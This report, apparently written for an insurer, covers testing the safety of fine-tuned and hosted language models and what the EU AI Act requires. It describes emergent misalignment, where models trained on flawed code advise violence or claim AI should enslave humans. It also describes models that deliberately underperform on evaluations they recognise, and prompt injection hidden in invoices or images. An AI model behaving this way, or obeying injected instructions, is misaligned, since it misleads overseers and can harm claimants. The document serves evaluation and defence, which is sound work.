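Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model's answers to everyday questions unrelated to programming sometimes included malicious or violent advice, or claims that AI should enslave humans.

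On a chosen set of questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. But the chosen questions make the problem look more common than it is. The rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

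Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment are separate faults. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on the flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show emergent misalignment. A business that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The training data also differ from the harmless sets discussed above. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers another explanation, that a general tendency to behave badly is a more stable and efficient solution for the network than bad behaviour in only one domain.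 Experts surveyed failed to predict the effect, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as still contested.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best evidence on large models. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, and compared the results. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. So the largest models seem most at risk of this fault, unlike with weakened refusals.

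Researchers disagree about whether a business can avoid misalignment by stopping fine-tuning early. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because the Qwen model they tracked was still improving at its task after misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. Their result covers more models, but they call a stopping point safe when they detect no statistically significant misalignment, so a small amount could go undetected. With GPT-4o, where they could not choose the stopping point, training in much smaller steps reduced misalignment by 76.5%.

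Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, and none could learn at least 90% of the task before that happened. This result is more relevant to an insurer than the one for flawed code. If the insurer's old files contain letters that misled claimants about their rights, training on those files would mean training on bad advice. None of these studies used insurance files, so the size of the danger is unknown, but removing such letters is still sensible.

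### Why the safety score itself may mislead

If an insurer tests its model before and after fine-tuning, the difference between the two scores may have little to do with safety. Fraser and colleagues found that scores changed when they repeated the same test on the same model, usually more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In the most extreme case, versions of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their random seed fulfilled between 73 and 82% of the unsafe requests. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

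Cao and colleagues removed randomness from the models' answers and still found large differences between training runs. Three versions of the same model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, differed in their compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

The program that judges the answers can also make more errors on one model than on the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of these models then answered dangerous requests with a single letter or word, which was no use to anyone. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, when the actual problem was that the models could no longer hold a conversation. The insurer's model could develop the same fault if most of its training answers were just "approve" or "decline".

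Goh and colleagues describe keyword searches for refusals as one method of testing chatbots. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that these searches undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. Fine-tuning changes how a model words things, so searching for the phrases the original model typically used to refuse can make it look as if the fine-tuned model no longer refuses.

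Nikkumbh and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on harmless data in English, Korean and Chinese, a classifier flagged 17.9% of Korean answers to attack prompts, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found a rise of 6 to 10 points, compared with the classifier's 14. One of the researchers, reading under the same conditions, detected no significant rise. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting in part to a change of style.

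The same study found no detectable change in English, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem. The Korean rise was about as large when the researchers left Korean out of the training data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports results for three families of models trained on data in nine languages. Compliance with unsafe prompts rose as much as fourfold in some combinations of training and test language.

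Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe could also depend on the benchmark and the judge. They combined 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks and used two automatic judges, one to detect harmful content and one to detect compliance.

### A fair before-and-after comparison

The insurer should keep a copy of the original model and test it alongside the fine-tuned one, with the same prompts, instructions, temperature, filters and judge. It shouldn't use the developer's published score as the "before" figure, because the developer probably used a different set-up. It should run each prompt several times on both models, so that one lucky answer doesn't decide the result.

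A business should test the version it will deploy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by how well the resulting model does its job, then measuring that model's safety. Otherwise a team may be reassured by a version that is safe but drafts decisions too poorly for anyone to deploy. If the data team later retrains the model, it needs to repeat the tests, even with the same data and settings, because runs with different seeds can differ a lot.

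The prompts should come from at least two public benchmarks and from the insurer's own work, in every language its staff and claimants use. They should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how an arsonist started a fire, to show whether the model has begun to refuse too much. Cao and colleagues had their judges sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. Keeping incoherent answers separate avoids an error in Llama Guard's results.

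People should then read a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample needs to include answers the automatic judge passed as well as those it flagged.

Even a careful comparison of this kind would miss much of what the insurer cares about. Most of these studies measure responses to openly harmful requests, which a claims handler is unlikely to make. The insurer needs to know whether fine-tuning has made the model more likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, or to recommend rejecting valid claims. A fall in refusals is a warning that other safe behaviour may have changed too, but it doesn't measure either risk. To test for these risks, the insurer can run its own forged invoices and difficult claims through both models in the same way.

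### What suppliers' screening can catch

A business that fine-tunes a hosted model sends its data to the supplier, which can inspect the data and the resulting model before letting anyone use it. The simplest check is a filter that looks for harmful text in the training examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that this filter cannot catch harmless examples that weaken refusals, because they contain no harmful text.

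*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough check. For each fine-tuning job, an AI agent received the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent could read training examples, question both models and run a safety benchmark. The test set contained five benign jobs and eight malicious ones designed to get past ordinary content filters.

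With its best combination of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 19.4% for the benchmark alone at the same rate. It still missed more than two in five. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it was estimated from 100 audits of only five benign jobs, and a supplier that handles thousands of customers' jobs would see much more variety.

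The agent looks for customers who intend harm, which the insurer does not. Egler and colleagues found that well-meant jobs with accidental side effects were hard to classify. When the agent noticed a real weakness in such a model and rated it as risky, this counted as an error in the experiment. A supplier that tunes its screening to avoid such "errors" will let through the regressions that an honest customer would want to hear about, so approval of a fine-tuning job is weak evidence that the model still refuses what it refused before. The model that drafts claim decisions did not get even this check, because the insurer trained it on its own machines.

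## What does a clean test result prove, and when does it expire?

Suppose the insurer sends its payment assistant 300 forged invoices, each hiding an instruction to approve the claim, and the assistant pays none of them. That rules out a high failure rate, but the assistant could still fail often enough for a fraudster who keeps trying to exploit it. The result also applies only to the assistant as it was on the day of the test.

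### What 300 clean trials rule out

Assume that every forged invoice has the same chance, p, of getting paid, and that the trials are independent. The chance that none of the 300 is paid is then (1 − p)^300. If p were 1%, that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher p would make a clean result even less likely, so the insurer can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on p, the failure rate. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of clean trials. The lower bound is zero whenever a test finds no failures, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1%.

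Even a low failure rate gives an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of success, as the figures for GPT-6 Sol showed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The table repeats the calculation for tests of other sizes.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
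|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The insurer would need almost 6,000 clean trials to be 95% confident that a fraudster with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Software could generate that many invoices, which is more than a small team could produce by hand.

Public benchmarks are mostly smaller than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight, including AdvBench (520 prompts) and a version of SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). Kaur still argues that a clean result can be good evidence if the failure in question is fairly common. With 520 clean prompts, the odds that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% improve almost 14-fold. The same result improves the odds of a 0.05% failure rate rather than 0.1% only 1.3-fold. For failures rarer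 than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds. A business worried about such rare failures needs another kind of protection, such as a payment cap in ordinary software.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than many teams expect. If fine-tuning raised the failure rate from 2% to 5%, a test with 100 prompts per model would find about two failures before and five after, a gap that chance could easily produce. The insurer would need about 590 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% "power") at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. Smaller differences take many more prompts, and Kaur calculates that confirming a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take 4,670 per model by the same standard.

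### Why real tests prove less than this

These figures are too optimistic, because real trials are rarely independent. A team asked for 300 forged invoices is likely to invent a dozen attacks and write 25 variations of each. If variations of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides less information than 300 independent trials would. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per attack and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

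The failure rate is also an average. A rate of 1% might mean that every forged invoice has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being accepted, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. In the second case, a fraudster who finds the right wording can reuse it until someone notices.

Attackers adapt after each failure, and so do skilled testers. Kaur therefore counts a hundred probes as a single trial when one tester runs them all and adjusts each based on the last. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

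A few such campaigns can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur describes a hypothetical team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign by this team would be as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts that trigger no failure, when the failure being sought occurs once in a thousand prompts. But the insurer would learn little from the success rate of a team that would break almost every system, safe or not. The insurer can check its testers by giving them a copy of the assistant with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build such controls but almost never report how their testers performed on them.

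Errors in judging the answers distort the result further. For the payment assistant, the insurer can check whether money moved. For the assistant that drafts decisions, a person or another model has to judge the text, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how their errors enter the score:

measured failure rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

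If the judge catches only half of the real failures, 300 unflagged answers support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. The judge's errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. In the paper's example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it measures failure rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of error on each. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flagged about 3% of the fine-tuned model's safe answers, and none of the original's, would produce the whole apparent rise from 2% to 5%.

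*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs. A single answer gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. A report should count prompts and answers separately, because repeating a prompt does not test a new one. Kaur criticises Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 on this point. The card reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

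Even a large and accurate test may use the wrong prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The insurer has an advantage over most researchers because it has its own files on attempted fraud.

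### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. Kaur cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they had detected. A model might detect the test from the forged invoices' invented company names or round sums, or because 300 arrive in a row.

If a model recognises the test and becomes more cautious, that caution explains all 300 clean results, and another 3,000 would add little evidence. Checking the testers' skill on a deliberately weakened copy of the model doesn't solve this, because the copy may not recognise the test in the same way.

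The insurer can make the test harder for the assistant to recognise. It could alter genuine invoices instead of inventing new ones, mix them with honest claims, and send them through the usual channel at the usual pace, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account. It could also compare the assistant's behaviour during the test with its logs from live use. If the assistant queries far more invoices during the test than in an ordinary week, the team should distrust the clean result. Even without such a gap, the assistant may have recognised the test.

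### Is red teaming theatre?

Some researchers doubt that companies' red teaming has much effect on their decisions. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied public reports of six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The exercises often had vague aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to repeat easy attacks, so harder ones may have gone untried. All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model.

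That last finding is less damning than it sounds, because a company can fix a fault before releasing the model. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. The exercises all took place before 2024, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more testing than they disclose.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could shut off the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. Testers were often junior, and in one government project six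 of them faced 17 senior engineers. Few teams had done any research on the product's users, and some only checked whether the system would produce words from an official list.

The interviewees came through professional networks and personal referrals, so the study can't show how common these problems are. The insurer's circumstances also differ from theirs, but a test in the week before launch would put its staff under much the same pressure.

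A second study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), covers businesses more like the insurer. It draws on interviews with 19 people who build products mostly on other companies' models, in fields such as health care, law and education. It concerns evaluation in general, including tests of quality, and relies on participants' own accounts of what they did. Seventeen of them struggled to turn results into improvements. They could not tell from a poor score whether to change the instructions, the document search or the model. One participant had asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, and got no answer.

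Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation while designing the product, and changing one component at a time so the team can see what helped. The insurer should also decide before the test what result would delay the launch, because otherwise staff can explain away an inconvenient failure.

The choice of testers and test material also affects which harms a team finds. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. They found that these practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out the setting, the type of conversation and the particular user. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and took part in three public red-teaming events. They object that the public gets to test only finished systems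 and has no say during development. For the insurer, this is a reason to involve claims handlers and some customers early, because a security specialist may never think of the confused but honest claimant who uploads the wrong document.

### What practitioners reply

Microsoft's red team gives the fullest defence in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products up to October 2024. The team agrees with the critics that a benchmark cannot establish a product's safety. It starts with the harm that could result in a particular setting, then works back to the ways someone might cause it. It imitates ordinary users as well as attackers, since a person in distress can get a harmful answer without trying to.

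Two cases show what this kind of testing can find. In one, a model usually refused a dangerous request typed as text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared as writing on an image. An insurer that accepts photographs of damaged cars would want to try that attack. In the other, testers found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which let an attacker reach internal systems through a specially made file. A test of the language model alone would have missed this fault. The product's engineers updated the component and cut off its access to the network.

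Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and repair that make a product more expensive to attack, ideally until an attack costs more than the attacker could gain. They do not claim that their work proves a product safe. They use software to try many attacks but rely on people to choose which risks to test and to judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine.

This is a company's account of its own work. It gives no failure rates and no comparison with products that nobody red-teamed, so it can't show how many faults the team missed. It does show that red teaming can find serious weaknesses and lead to repairs. Feffer and colleagues agree that it can find such weaknesses, noting that in all six of their cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism applies mainly to companies that use red teaming as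 a certificate of safety. The insurer has good reason to pay for red teaming, but it should treat a clean report as limited evidence of safety.

### Changes that end a result's validity

A test result applies to a particular system, group of users and set of attacks. When one of these changes, the insurer has to decide which tests to repeat.

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold | What the insurer should repeat |
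|---|---|---|
| Model version, including a newly fine-tuned one | Any learned behaviour may differ, including refusals | The full set of tests |
| Instructions | A new sentence can weaken or contradict an old rule | Tests of the rules in the instructions, plus a sample of the rest |
| Data source | New documents can carry hidden instructions or expose private files | Injection and access tests using the new source |
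| Tool | The same successful attack can now do more damage | Attacks that try to misuse the tool, alone and combined with others |
| User group | New users ask different things and may have other motives | Tests written with those users in mind |
| Class of attack | Nobody tried it before | The new attack on every assistant it could affect |

A change of instructions can have serious effects, even though it needs no training and takes minutes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, suffered three incidents in 2025 after rogue employees or faulty updates changed its system prompt. But a small edit doesn't justify repeating 6,000 trials. The insurer can keep a shorter set of its most serious attacks, run it after every edit, and run the full set if an attack that previously failed now succeeds.

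A clean test result can become outdated even if the software stays the same. If the insurer opens its claims assistant to outside repair shops as well as its own staff, people who can profit from deceiving the assistant can now type directly into it. New attacks matter too. Once someone discovers that text written on an image gets past a model's refusals, an earlier text-only test is incomplete for any assistant that accepts photographs.

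A fixed schedule is therefore a poor substitute for watching for changes. An annual test may come eleven months after a new payment tool went live. ETSI's baseline requirements call for new testing after a major update. Periodic tests are still useful as a backstop, because small edits accumulate and staff may fail to report them.

### When the supplier changes the model without notice

The insurer can only respond to changes it knows about, but the company that hosts the payment assistant's model can alter the model at any time. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) warn in *Test Before You Deploy* that hosted services change without a new version number, and that these updates can break an application's format or weaken its safety rules.

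*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by sending models a query every hour and comparing the probabilities they assigned to possible next pieces of text. It identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) run by seven providers. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A model with public parameters can still change for its users because the hosting company controls which copy it runs and how. The researchers had no independent record of when changes occurred. When they asked two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, both declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

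According to the paper, this kind of monitoring costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods, but it works only if the host reveals the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts for which different outputs are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model noticeably changes how often each one appears.

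The insurer can't tell from either method whether a change made the model less safe. A version that is faster but no less safe could set off the alarm, and a daily run of 20 forged invoices would be far too small to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 5%. The insurer needs the cheap monitor to detect a change and the larger test to find out whether it affects safety.

Chishti and Oyinloye propose a similar arrangement. The business writes down how the model must behave, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks an update until it passes. In their exploratory trial on several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks revealed losses that did not show in the overall scores. A business can block an update only if the supplier lets it stay on the old version for a while. Otherwise it learns of the change afterwards and, while it tests again, can only accept the risk or restrict the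 assistant, for example by sending every payment to a person for approval.

Silent changes also make compliance records less reliable. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers are using. If the insurer recorded only a product name when it tested the payment assistant, it may later be unable to show which model passed.

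## What does EU law require of businesses that deploy or change a model?

The EU's AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing only of developers of the most powerful models. A business that buys an AI product and uses it as the seller intended has no such duty under the Act. But it can take on much heavier duties if it puts its own name on certain systems, changes them substantially or gives them a new purpose.

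The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Building a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service, so a business can be a provider without selling anything. The insurer is only a deployer of the claims assistant it bought, but it is both provider and deployer of the fine-tuned assistant and the payment assistant because its own staff put them together.

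Duties also depend on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes nine banned practices, a class of "high-risk" systems with detailed rules, and lower-risk systems with few or no rules. When it prepared the Act, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

| Role | Main duties on testing and records | Does the Act require adversarial testing? |
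|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, document the tests | Yes, by name |
| Provider of any other general-purpose model | Document the model for authorities and for those who build on it | No |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test before release, make the system resistant to attack, keep signed test reports | Not by name, but it is hard to comply without it |
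| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs | No |

### Are the insurer's assistants high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. The Act also counts AI safety components in products such as medical devices as high-risk. The law firm Cooley, in its summary of this year's amendments, also lists insurance as a high-risk use. But the Annex III entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and does not mention claims handling. On a plain reading, none of the insurer's three assistants is high-risk, including the one that pays out money.

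The list reflects threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fraud that costs the insurer money has no bearing on it. The result can therefore look odd when the assistants are ranked by how much damage an attacker could do. A claimant whom the insurer wrongly turned down could suffer real harm, but the legislators did not list claims decisions.

Some duties still apply. Because the payment assistant interacts with customers, the insurer, as its provider, must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI.

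The Commission has been slow to explain which systems count as high-risk. It missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classifying them and issued a draft on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It took comments until 23 June and planned further guidelines on the duties themselves (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The draft makes the provider responsible for classifying a system, under the supervision of national authorities (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The insurer therefore has to do this itself for the two assistants it built, and it should write down its reasons.

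The answer would change if the insurer used AI to propose health insurance premiums. Suppose it plans to do so with a system called the pricing assistant.

### What model developers must test, and whom they must tell

A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

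Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in order to find and reduce systemic risks. Those risks would include a model helping someone make a chemical weapon, but not an assistant accepting a forged invoice as genuine.

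artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires the record of these tests to include the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them and, where applicable, a detailed description of internal or external red teaming. The provider gives this record to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request, but customers have no right to see it.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents,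 including how they had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. This applies whether or not the model carries systemic risk.

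The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers only the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, technical requirements, and the data used for training, testing and validation. It omits evaluation results, adversarial tests and known weaknesses. An insurer could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how it fails under attack. That is a reasonable reading of Article 53, but a developer could reply that it has supplied everything on the list and that the rest is a trade secret, which the same article protects.

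The Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. Signatories promise to update their documentation when something relevant changes, including for new versions of the same model. This could help the insurer deal with the silent updates that make test records unreliable, if the developer considers those updates relevant.

The right to information also depends on how the insurer got its model:

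- **The bought assistant.** The right belongs to the supplier, which built the product. The insurer gets only what its contract gives it. The European Commission adds that an employer that buys its staff licences for an existing model is not the model's provider and need not check that the model complies with the Act.
- **The payment assistant.** The insurer built this system on a hosted model, so it can ask the model's provider for the documentation directly.
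- **The fine-tuned assistant.** The insurer may have no right at all. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless they carry systemic risk. Being able to download a model is not enough for this exemption. If the licence restricts who may use, change or redistribute the model, its provider normally still owes the documentation.

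### What the provider of a high-risk system must test

If the pricing assistant is sold or used in the EU once the high-risk rules apply, its provider must meet a much fuller set of requirements. Under Article 9, the provider has to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A team that decides what counts as failure after seeing the results breaks this rule. The provider also has to run enough tests for the thresholds it sets. If it sets the maximum failure rate at 0.1%, for example, 300 trials without a failure are far too few to show that the system meets that limit.

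Article 9 allows some risk to remain. The provider must judge whether that risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and must tell deployers about it where necessary.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the system to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, output or performance. It lists attacks on the training data and on ready-made components such as a pre-trained model, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks that extract confidential information. It does not list prompt injection, which hardly anyone discussed when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but an instruction hidden in a medical report is an input designed to make the model err.

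Article 15 requires resistance to attack without prescribing how a provider should establish it. A provider could in theory rely on design alone, but it would struggle to show that a system built on a language model withstands hostile inputs if nobody had tested it with any.

The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years. Annex IV requires it to include the testing procedures, the data and metrics used, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. For most uses on the Annex III list, including insurance pricing, the provider checks its own compliance, so nobody independent has to read the test reports before the system goes live. A national authority can demand the documentation later.

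The instructions that deployers receive with a high-risk system must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known circumstances that could affect it. An insurer that buys a pricing assistant will therefore have a legal basis for several of the questions it should ask its suppliers.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. For a pricing assistant it had bought, the insurer would have to:

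- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

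If the insurer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

Nothing on this list requires adversarial testing, or any test before use. Monitoring means watching normal operation, which could reveal an attack in progress but would not show whether an untried attack would work.

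This makes some sense, because the provider can usually test more thoroughly than a deployer and can fix what it finds. But the drafting gives deployers an incentive not to test hard. Once a deployer has reason to suspect a risk, it must report the risk and suspend the system, and testing hard makes it more likely to find such a reason. The duty to monitor only partly offsets this incentive.

Deployers have no testing duty, but they can't leave all the evidence to their suppliers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to deployers of high-risk systems, calls the belief that compliance "is the vendor's job" a common misconception. A deployer has to be able to show how it uses, monitors and logs each system, and how staff escalate problems.

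If EU financial law already governs a financial institution's internal controls, complying with that law satisfies the duty to monitor, and the institution keeps the AI logs with its other regulatory records. The insurer should be able to use this rule, though its existing controls may have been designed for statistical pricing models, which aren't vulnerable to prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions.

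A business that uses AI to price life or health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment. The assessment describes how the insurer will use the system, who it could harm and how, and what the insurer will do if that happens. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template in November and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The insurer could hardly describe the likely harms well without looking for them, although the assessment isn't an adversarial test either.

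Other EU laws do require testing for all of the insurer's assistants. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that handles personal data to have a process for regularly testing its security measures, where appropriate to the risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most insurers to test the computer systems that support their critical functions at least once a year. Neither law mentions prompt injection, but an insurer whose payment assistant can read claimants' files would have trouble explaining to a data protection authority why it had tested the database but not the assistant that searches it.

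### How a deployer becomes a provider

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a deployer or anyone else can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

If the insurer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, it becomes the system's provider. This would happen, for example, if it bought a pricing assistant and offered it to brokers as its own product. The parties can divide the provider's duties differently by contract.

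The insurer **substantially modifies** a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it when assessing the system, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

**Change of purpose.** The insurer puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. This includes general-purpose systems. Suppose underwriters paste applicants' medical histories into an office chatbot and ask for a premium. If the insurer makes this its regular practice, it has arguably turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and become its provider, with all the testing and documentation duties described above. The insurer may not notice, because it has not bought or changed any software.

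Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect rather than its size. If the insurer fine-tunes a bought pricing assistant on its own files and the model becomes easier to manipulate, the system may no longer meet Article 15, and a few hours of training could be enough to cause this. The insurer can't tell without testing the system before and after the change. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until these are final, an insurer that wants to fine-tune a high-risk product should ask the provider to include the planned changes in its own assessment, because a change that the provider has foreseen and assessed does not normally count as substantial.

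Once the insurer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system in question but must help the new provider. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this help includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. These are among the things Annex XII leaves out.

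The right does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider can do that with a sentence in its terms of use, and many will have good reason to. An insurer whose underwriters had misused the office chatbot could then have a provider's duties but no right to the chatbot's test results.

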